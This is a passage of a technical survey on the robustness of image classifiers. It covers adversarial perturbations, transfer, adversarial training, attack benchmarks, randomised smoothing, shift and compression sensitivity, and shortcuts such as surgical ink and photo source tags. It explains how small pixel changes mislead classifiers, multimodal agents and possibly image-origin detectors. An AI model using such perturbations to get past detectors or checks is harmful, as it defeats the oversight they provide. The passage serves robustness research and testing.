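"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each training photograph was changed slightly so that an existing network would report a chosen category, then labelled with that category. A new network was trained on the results and tested on unaltered photographs. When the new labels were chosen at random, it was right on 63.3% of the test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original photographs. In a harsher version, each category always received the same wrong label, so that every dog might be labelled "cat", for example. A network that had learned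 the visible shapes would then have called real dogs cats and done worse than guessing, but the new network was right on 43.7%. The pixel changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to identify their subjects.

The two explanations are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose images in category A are on average half a grey level brighter than those in category B, and each of an image's 150,528 values also varies independently by about 20 grey levels. Nobody could see the difference. But the average of all the values varies by only 20/√150,528, or about 0.05 grey levels, so a classifier that adds them up would make less than one error in a million images. Darkening every value in an image from category A by one grey level would then make the classifier report the wrong category almost every time. The brightness difference does predict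 the category, although people do not use it, and the classifier is vulnerable because it adds up many tiny amounts. Real photographs are more complicated, because neighbouring pixels vary together.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that two replies limit their claim. Gabriel Goh calculated that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy when the new labels are random. His objection doesn't apply to the stricter version, in which visible features indicate the wrong label. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that cause errors but don't teach a new network to classify well, so predictive patterns are not the only cause of the vulnerability.

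Researchers also disagree about whether the patterns mean anything to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans, unlike robust features such as edges and combinations of colours. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small parts of patterns people recognise, and look arbitrary only when a perturbation isolates them. Others may be shortcuts that arise by accident in a particular image collection. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images. They did better than chance on most of the images, so at least some of the patterns are partly visible.

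The experiments so far all used content classifiers, but the gradient calculation works just as well on an origin detector that is a neural network. A detector that ignored every change of a few grey levels might also miss the trace of image generation it looks for.

### Transfer between networks

Pixel changes computed for one network often cause errors in others, including networks with a different design or different training images. Szegedy and colleagues computed the smallest changes that would mislead one digit classifier and tried them on a smaller one. These changes caused errors on 20.3% of the digits, while larger random noise caused none. Changes computed for the smaller classifier caused errors on 6.6% of the digits when tried on the larger one. Modest rates are unsurprising, because the changes were barely large enough to mislead the network they were computed for.

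Both explanations predict some transfer. If two networks learn similar weights from similar data, changes aligned with one set will partly align with the other. If both rely on the same predictive patterns, altering those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues checked the second prediction with five network designs and found that the original network's perturbations most often misled the designs that had learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

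Keeping a classifier's weights secret gives only partial protection, and so does combining several networks. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve digit classifiers, and perturbations computed for the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of the digits. Perturbations computed for just one member caused errors on 87.9%. Kurakin and colleagues found that some perturbations still cause errors after the image is printed.

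A test that uses only perturbations computed for another network can make a classifier look much safer than it is, because they are normally less effective than perturbations computed for the classifier itself.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train a network on perturbed images with the correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

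minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner part searches for the change δ within the budget that most increases the loss on an image. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on these changed images. In practice, the software runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the weights using the results. It has to compute new perturbations every time because the weights have changed since the last ones were computed. With seven steps of PGD, each update needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

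Training on weaker perturbations takes less computation but may not protect against stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step changes and allowed large changes to the pixels, the networks learned to handle those changes but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters. Small networks trained against PGD reported the same category for every image, although they could learn to classify well from ordinary images.

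A large network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 did better. The table gives its accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Change to the test images | Correct reports |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

The same network scores 86% or 46% depending on how the tester computes the perturbations. The last row shows only that perturbations made for an ordinary network transfer badly to this one, not that perturbations in general are almost harmless. A claim about robustness therefore needs to include the method, the number of steps and the network that supplied the gradients, as well as the budget.

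Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. The same type of network classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly after normal training, but 87.3% after adversarial training. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which the defence takes away patterns that are useful but fragile. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on one-step changes reduced a digit classifier's error rate on unaltered digits from 1.14% to about 0.78%.

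### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right after a program has searched for a harmful change within the budget. If the search is poor, this figure will be too high. The search often fails because of gradient masking, in which the slopes are too flat or irregular to guide it even though harmful changes exist.

AutoAttack, a test that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, reduces this risk by combining four searches. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different losses. A third looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between categories. The fourth tries square blocks of altered pixels and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four searches. *AUTO-ART*,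 a review of such tests (Talluri, 2026), reports that Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-examine more than 50 defended networks. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the network's developers had claimed, often by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack gives an upper limit on a network's robustness, not a guarantee. Talluri cites a later method that found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Some defences that involve chance, such as adding noise to an image and having a generative model clean it up, also looked robust only because testers had calculated the gradients incorrectly or had run the random step too few times.

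A simple check can also expose an impossible claim. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of up to 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. The 70% figure therefore reflected a weak search for changes that cause errors.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 networks on the leaderboard with undefended networks of the same or similar design. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered images.

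| Images | Budget | Defended networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against matched undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |

On ImageNet, the loss of 8.5 points means 85 more errors per 1,000 ordinary photographs. In return, an average of 46.7% of the reports stay correct under AutoAttack. But 73.1% were correct before the attack, so changing each value by at most four grey levels can still make more than a third of the initially correct reports wrong. The last row looks best partly because its budget is smaller. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by only about 2.3 grey levels.

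The losses are approximate. Bunzel took the accuracy of the undefended networks from published sources and did not retrain them under the same conditions. About half of the comparisons across the leaderboard use a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. All 30 ImageNet comparisons use the exact design, but their results range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

The best ImageNet entry on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 78.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.1% when the images are altered to cause an error. Defended networks have become more accurate on ordinary photographs, from an average of 63% for those published in 2019 to 77% for those from 2024. Bunzel reports that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best current defence.

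A good position on it is also weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. According to Talluri, a study of 16 networks tried nine types of perturbation at 20 strengths and found that, under the worst combination, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. These budgets do not cover stickers or patches.

RobustBench's four rankings do not cover multimodal models either. These models use a neural network to convert an image into numbers for the language model, so anyone with access to the weights can calculate gradients for the pixels in the same way. Talluri cites work by Wu and colleagues that found systematic weaknesses in agents, programs that use a multimodal model to carry out tasks. Perturbed images disrupted the agents' ability to link words to objects in the picture and to use tools. These tasks differ from choosing one of 1,000 categories, so the ImageNet percentages do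 not apply to them. A tester has to measure separately how often a multimodal model's report changes, after deciding which differently worded answers count as the same report.

### Do robust classifiers see what people see?

If adversarial training removes patterns that people do not use, it might make classifiers categorise images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* by comparing four networks, adversarially trained on ImageNet, in pairs. For each pair, a search program adjusted the input of an image generator until the networks disagreed, with one reporting, say, "lion" and the other "race car". This produced 1,008 strange but object-like pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture.

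Each network agreed with individual participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. Agreement between networks and people stayed near 50% even on pictures that all ten participants had put in the same category.

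On every picture, exactly one of the two networks must match the participant's choice, so the four networks must average 50% whatever people choose. The informative result is that no network stood out, because one that categorised pictures as people do could have scored about 86%, which would have lowered the average of the others.

Reznik and colleagues also showed the same pictures to 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that had not been used to create them. The networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree measurably more with people. The pictures were selected because similar networks disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

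The study did not include undefended networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training makes a network's categories more or less like people's. Reznik and colleagues mention earlier work with simpler images in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary one disagreed. Adversarial training only requires a network's report to stay the same for images close to the training images. It does not directly specify where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should be among images further away.

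### A guarantee from random noise

AutoAttack can show that a harmful change exists, but it can't prove that there is none. Randomised smoothing can, within a certain distance. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing the method, which makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most frequent category. No change with a Euclidean distance below R can flip this combined report, where:

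R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

The noise follows a bell curve with a typical size of σ. The probability that a noisy copy falls into the most frequent category is p₁, and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1:

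R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The guarantee works because changing the image moves all its noisy copies by the same distance. If that distance is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds of copies largely overlap, so the votes cannot change much. In the worst case, a move of distance d lowers the leading category's position from 2.33 to 2.33 − d/σ. The position reaches zero when d is 2.33 × 0.5, or 1.16. The category's probability is then one half, and it ties with the runner-up.

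The guaranteed distance R is small for a large image. Changing all 150,528 values by one grey level gives a distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52, which is outside the guarantee. If every value changes by the same amount, the guarantee covers only about three quarters of a grey level. It does cover changing a single value from 0 to 255, which gives a distance of 1. A change larger than R will not necessarily cause an error, because the formula only rules out errors within that distance.

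The two probabilities aren't known exactly, so a tester has to estimate them by running the network many times. If all of 100 noisy copies receive the same category, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is at least 0.933, which reduces R to 0.75. If 100,000 copies all receive the same category, R rises to about 1.9, but each image then takes 100,000 runs. The guarantee also covers only whether the combined report stays the same, so if the report is wrong for the original image, it will be wrong for every image within the distance.

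More noise increases R only if the network can still recognise what the noisy copies show. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to about 128 grey levels. Noise that strong hides much of the detail in a photograph and would probably hide most generation traces too.

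## What compression, resizing and small shifts do to classifiers of content

Ordinary processing and slight camera movements leave most reports about content unchanged. But moving a photograph by one pixel changes roughly 2% to 14% of the reports from widely used networks, and strong blur, noise or compression can lower accuracy much further.

### Why one pixel can matter

Many content classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so weights that respond to a dog's ear respond equally wherever the ear is. If the ear moves one pixel to the right, the response also moves one pixel, and the sum of all responses stays the same. Since the 1980s, designers have therefore expected these networks to report the same thing when an object shifts.

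The expectation fails because most networks also discard values between layers to save computation, a step called subsampling. Suppose one row of a layer's output is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the network keeps every second value, starting with the first. The next layer receives 0, 0, 0, 0. If the picture moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the next layer receives 1, 1, 1, 1. This effect is called aliasing, in which a fine pattern sampled too coarsely turns into a different one.

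A shift of two pixels would do no harm in this example, because the row would look the same again. But networks subsample several times, and the smallest shift certain to be harmless grows at each step. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives a combined factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a photograph classifier. Its output is therefore certain to stay exactly the same only when the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is 1 in 3,600 possible shifts. Vision transformers, a newer design, have a similar weakness because they cut the picture into fixed squares, and a shift moves the object relative to the cuts.

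The standard fix in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. For example, averaging each value with its neighbour turns the row 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. This erases the fine pattern, but the network then samples the same values however the row is shifted.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) adds this blur to existing networks. In one example, max-pooling keeps the largest value in each group of two, so the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one pixel first gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur before the subsampling, the two results are closer but still differ: 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75.

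Later layers can also reintroduce shift sensitivity after blurring. Azulay and Weiss blurred a row containing a single 1 and kept every second value. Depending on the position of the 1, this left 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, so the total doesn't depend on the position. But if the next step replaces every value below 5 with zero, the totals become 0 and 6. Networks apply rules of this kind after almost every layer, so blurring reduces shift sensitivity but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

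### How often shifts and rotations flip reports

Azulay and Weiss tested networks that were standard at the time on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square from each photograph, resized it to the network's input size and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. For three common designs, this changed 5% to 14% of the reports. In another test, they shrank each photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, which changed 11% to 29% of the reports.

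The higher figures come from pictures unlike those in the training set. ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are nearly all centred close-ups of the face, so a network can do well in training without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner. Even with ordinary crops, flips were rare for photographs that closely resembled training images and approached 30% for those that did not. Two published versions of the same design, ResNet50, flipped on 6% and 14% of the crops, so a flip rate measured on one trained network may not apply to another with the same name.

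Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested rotations as well as shifts in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. After one random rotation of up to 30 degrees and one random shift of up to 24 pixels, it classified 63.4% correctly, so at least 12.6% of its answers changed from right to wrong. Random shifts alone lowered accuracy to 73.2%, and random rotations alone lowered it to 67.9%. When the researchers tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each photograph, and counted a photograph as correct only if the classifier was right every time, accuracy fell to 31.4%.

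Rotation can push part of an object out of the frame, which could explain some of these errors, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test on a larger black canvas that kept the whole photograph in view. Accuracy fell even more under a random change, from 73.6% to 46.6%, which means missing content cannot be the main cause.

Larger training sets have not removed the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested DINOv2 and open-CLIP, two networks trained on very large image collections, alongside networks trained only on ImageNet. They resized each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, cut out a 224 × 224 square and moved the square, which is similar to turning a camera very slightly. They used 1,000 photographs in which the object stayed in view throughout. The table gives the share of reports that flipped after a random shift, and the share that at least one permitted shift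 could flip.

| Network | Accuracy | Random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Random shift, up to 9 pixels | Worst shift, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| open-CLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |

ConvNeXt-L, which was trained only on ImageNet, was about as stable as DINOv2. Open-CLIP was trained on 2 billion captioned images but was no more stable than ResNet50. The test method may explain part of open-CLIP's instability, because Shifman and Weiss used the labels of the most similar photographs as its output instead of training a final layer for the task.

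The paper's best-known figure, that a one-pixel shift affects about 40% of images, refers to image matching, not changed labels. Shifman and Weiss also used each network to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same category, and for about 40% of images at least one shift changed which picture it found. That matters for image search, but the 40% figure is several times the rate at which the reported category changed.

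### Multimodal models

Multimodal models change their answers at similar rates. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash questions about 560 images, then asked again after shifting each image sideways by 4 to 16 pixels. Pixels that left one side reappeared on the other. Across all the shifts, 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's changed. At least one of the eight shifts changed the answer for 19% of the images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. These last two percentages rise with the number of altered copies tested, so they can be compared only between studies that tested the same number.

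Shrinking the images to 90% of their size changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 6% of Gemini's. In a separate test of an open model, 31% of questions about counting objects got a different answer after at least one shift, compared with 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced both commercial models, but a newer open model gave similar results. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B on about 14,000 images with multiple-choice questions. Shifts changed 6.2% of its answers, and for 16.8% of images the answer changed at least once. Rotations changed 12.2% of the answers. They also found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

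### Stable accuracy, unstable reports

Most of these changes can leave accuracy unaffected, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. In the test by Wani and colleagues, shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so 1,312 answers changed but the number of correct answers fell by only 76. The 1,312 changes matter more to a person who relies on a single report, because that report may depend on exactly how somebody cropped the picture.

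The evidence only partly supports the idea that most flips come from borderline images, like the mole photograph with a score of 0.52. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's confidence in an answer and its stability across altered copies. Answers that stayed the same under every visual change were right 88% of the time, compared with 79% for all answers.

But some reports change even when the model's original probabilities were not close to a tie. In one of their examples, a model stopped reporting two monarch butterflies after a two-pixel shift, and its probability for the answer varied widely across other small shifts rather than staying near one half. Azulay and Weiss measured how much a one-pixel shift changed the probability of the leading category, partly to check whether near-ties explained the changed reports they found. With ordinary crops, the average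 change was about 3 to 6 percentage points, including all the images whose report stayed the same.

A flip is therefore more likely when confidence is low, but it can still happen when confidence is high. Neither the correlation nor the average movement shows what share of flips began with the two highest scores nearly tied. A tester can measure that share by sorting the original images by the gap between those scores, dividing them into ten equal groups and counting the flips in each.

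### Noise, blur and weather: ImageNet-C

Shifts preserve almost all of a picture's detail, whereas noise and blur destroy some of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C to measure the effect of such damage. It applies 15 kinds of change, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's test photographs, making 75 altered versions of each. Every classifier is tested on the same changes, and no program searches for the most harmful one.

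Zhang published the results for a ResNet50 that misclassified 23.8% of unaltered photographs. The table gives its error rate for each change, averaged over the five strengths.

| Type | Error rates |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 68.7%, shot 71.1%, impulse 74.0% |
| Blur | defocus 61.4%, frosted glass 73.4%, motion 61.4%, zoom 63.9% |
| Weather | snow 67.8%, frost 62.1%, fog 54.6%, brightness 32.0% |
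| Digital | contrast 61.3%, elastic distortion 55.2%, pixelation 55.2%, JPEG 46.3% |

The plain average is 60.6%. Because some changes are harder than others, researchers usually also report a normalised score. For each kind of change, they calculate:

corruption error = sum of the classifier's five error rates / sum of AlexNet's five error rates

The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet50's mCE of 76.4% means that, on this average, it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. A network that makes fewer errors on clean photographs will usually make fewer on damaged ones too, so a lower mCE does not prove that a network copes better with damage. After allowing for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between AlexNet and the ResNet family.

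The error rates above come from an older design, so a large pretrained network needs its own test. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C omits rotations, shifts and objects that block part of the view. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't show that a classifier can handle cropped images.

A companion collection, ImageNet-P, measures stability instead of accuracy. It contains short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, and the score is how often a classifier's report changes between consecutive frames. For Zhang's ResNet50, the report changed 7.9% of the time on average, ranging from 3.0% for changes in brightness to 17.4% for one type of noise. Gradual resizing changed the report 11.3% of the time, more than twice the 4.9% for shifts.

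### When JPEG compression starts to matter

JPEG compression does less harm than most changes in ImageNet-C, but it still raised ResNet50's error rate from 23.8% to 46.3%. The second figure is an average over five compression strengths, so it does not show the quality setting at which losses begin. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) compared several settings for ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Compression at quality 25 did not reduce accuracy on unattacked images, but quality 5 caused a large drop for the transformer. This suggests that losses in average accuracy become substantial somewhere below quality 25, well below the settings that can affect an origin detector. The comparison did not count how many images changed label.

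How much detail an image can lose before it matters also depends on what distinguishes the categories. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) tested networks that sort photographs of household and medical waste. It measured performance by macro-F1, which combines recall with the share of reports that are correct for each category, then averages the categories equally. Strong JPEG compression lowered macro-F1 from 98.0% to 96.7% for ConvNeXt-T and from 97.4% to 96.1% for EfficientNet-B0. Reducing the resolution lowered it to 96.4% and 94.7%, respectively. A classifier that has to find a faint texture in a skin photograph could lose much more, so these small drops are no guide to how classifiers would perform in medical use.

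The waste study also used compression to test whether the networks had learned to recognise poor image quality instead of the item itself. All the photographs in one category, malta peel, were small, low-resolution files, so a network relying on quality should have labelled degraded photographs of other items as malta peel. ConvNeXt-T did this for no images and EfficientNet-B0 for only four.

The effect of compression on a classifier depends on which details it discards as well as on the file size. JPEG's standard tables may discard some fine detail that a network uses. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) adjusted the compression to suit neural networks and compared it with ordinary JPEG at the same file size. In two examples, the small network MobileNetV2 misclassified the ordinary JPEG but correctly classified the adjusted one, which had clearer edges. The researchers chose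 these examples as illustrations, so they do not show how often this happens.

### Training on altered copies

Most classifiers train on random crops of each photograph. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without these crops, its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.8% on unaltered photographs and from 63.4% to 59.1% after a random rotation and shift.

| Training | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 combinations |
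|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy by 5.2 points on randomly altered photographs but lowered it by 10 points on unaltered ones. Another method tries ten random alterations of each training photograph and trains on the one with the highest loss. It raised accuracy by 9.8 points on randomly altered photographs without lowering it on the originals, but training took about six times as long.

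The gain from training on altered copies may not carry over to other changes. Azulay and Weiss trained networks on small pictures from CIFAR-10 and found that altered copies helped mainly within the range of alterations used in training. Training against tiny pixel perturbations does not solve the problem either. Engstrom and colleagues found that a network trained this way, also on CIFAR-10, was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one after a random rotation and shift.

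### Combining or choosing crops

An operator can have a network classify several altered copies of an image and take a vote, without retraining it. Randomised smoothing does much the same with noisy copies. Engstrom and colleagues used random copies rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size. For the standard ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on the worst of the 775 combinations of rotation and shift from 31.4% to 40.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.0% to 73.2%. Combining the vote with worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy to 56%. Every copy requires another run of the network, and because the copies are random, two votes on the same image can differ unless the software fixes the random choices.

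Shifman and Weiss proposed choosing one crop consistently instead. Their program uses pixel values to score every 140 × 140 crop of a 224 × 224 image, then passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the image moves by one pixel, the same crop usually still has the highest score, so the network receives identical input. The score does not have to locate the object and can even be calculated using a fixed random pattern, as long as the same crop always gets the same score.

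Their guarantee comes from counting crop positions. The original image and its one-pixel shifts together cover 87 positions in each direction, of which 83 are available in every version. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it is available in all of them is:

(83 / 87)² ≈ 0.91

At least 91% of reports should therefore stay the same under every one-pixel shift. The measured results were better, because a network often gives the same report for two different crops. For DINOv2, the share of reports that a one-pixel shift could change fell from 6.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. ConvNeXt-L lost more accuracy, falling from 83.5% to 78.9%. The benefit is smaller for larger shifts. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the share of DINOv2's reports that could change fell only from 15.8% to 10.6%.

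### Anti-aliased layers

Zhang's blurring layers improved both stability and accuracy. Without them, ResNet50 classified two random shifts of the same photograph differently 10.8% of the time, and the strongest blur tested on ImageNet reduced this to 8.7%. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though blurring removes information. The average error rate on ImageNet-C fell from 60.6% to 58.1%, and the error rate for JPEG compression fell from 46.3% to 42.8%. The layers have to be in place during training, so an operator cannot add them to a finished classifier without retraining it.

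Azulay and Weiss found much less improvement when they tested these networks on unusual pictures. With shrunken photographs on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the reports. A small network with no subsampling was perfectly stable on CIFAR-10 and as accurate as a similar network with subsampling, but this approach requires too much computation for large photographs.

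*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes networks that still subsample, but select which values to keep based on the values themselves rather than fixed positions. These networks are perfectly stable when pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. When a camera moves, however, one strip of the scene leaves the frame and a new one enters. Shifman and Weiss tested a later network with the same kind of guarantee on realistic one-pixel shifts, and 2.7% of its reports still changed under at least one such shift.

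## Added marks, text and stickers

A line of ink, a written word or a sticker can change the report on a whole image while covering only a small part of it. Most classifiers combine evidence from all over the picture, so strong evidence from one corner can outweigh weaker evidence from everywhere else. In the linear classifier described earlier, changing all 150,528 inputs by one grey level shifted z by up to 5.9. A mark of 20 × 20 pixels covers only 1,200 of those inputs, or 0.8%, but it can change each of them by half the scale. With the same weights of 0.01 or −0.01, that shifts z by up to:

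1,200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 6.0

A mark with random colours typically shifts z by only about √1,200 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.17, because most of the changes cancel out. So if an everyday mark matters, the classifier may have learned during training to associate it with a category, which makes the mark a shortcut, or it may read the mark as a word. A sticker can also carry a pattern that a program has computed to dominate the score.

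### Surgical ink on skin photographs

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how this ink affects a melanoma classifier trained on more than 120,000 close-up skin images and approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink, and also cropped the images to exclude the ink. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

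| Version | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 | 22 | 15.9% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 58 | 23 | 54.2% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 3 | 23 | 2.8% | 0.993 |

The ink added 41 false alarms, so the classifier's report changed for at least 41 of the 107 harmless moles. Melanomas made up 22 of the 39 lesions flagged without ink, but only 23 of the 81 flagged with it. The AUROC fell much less because most melanomas still scored higher than most moles.

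The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the images without any ink, so cropping did more than remove the ink. It also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame. The first two rows are therefore the right comparison for the effect of the ink.

Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink appeared mostly on melanomas in the training images. They linked the ink to the false alarms using heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the score. The network therefore probably learned a shortcut, but confirming where the shortcut came from would require retraining the network on images in which ink is equally common in both classes.

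Whether a mark gives a classifier a shortcut depends partly on which categories the classifier has to separate. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study, kept photographs with surgical marks. All the lesions needed removal and none was benign, so the ink could not help a network separate melanomas from harmless moles. But the study acknowledges that surgeons might outline thick melanomas more often than thin ones, which could give a network a new shortcut for telling one type of melanoma from another.

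### The source tag on horse photographs

Researchers call this kind of error the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions but relied on the questioners' facial expressions, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

The best-known example in image classification comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the collection's horse pictures contain a source tag, a small line of text crediting the photographer. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had copyright marks.

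One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small patches across a picture. The other was a deep neural network. Both were highly accurate on the test photographs, which came from the same collection and so contained the same tags. To find out what each relied on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the score f(x) and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer, so that the shares R add up to the original score:

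R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

The largest shares were in the corner with the tag for the Fisher vector classifier, and on the horse and rider for the deep network. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly changed the deep network's. When the researchers added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its report from "car" to "horse".

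The deep network had a different shortcut. It accepted only square images, so software filled the space around images of other shapes. Around pictures of aeroplanes, this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers missed the shortcut when they inspected heat maps by eye, and found it only with a program that groups similar heat maps. A border added only to make an image square can therefore act as a mark.

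Deep networks can also learn to use the source tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained another design, VGG16, on the same collection, and its analysis of one horse photograph gave the tag high relevance. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found that a network trained to treat horses as anomalies also picked out the tags, bars, grids and fences. Both results come from heat maps, which do not measure how many reports would change without the tag.

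### Masking, cropping and adding the mark

A heat map suggests where a shortcut might be, but a tester has to change the image and score it again to find out whether the classifier's report depends on the mark.

| Change | Result that points to the mark | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the mark | The score for the reported category falls sharply | The cover is itself a new mark |
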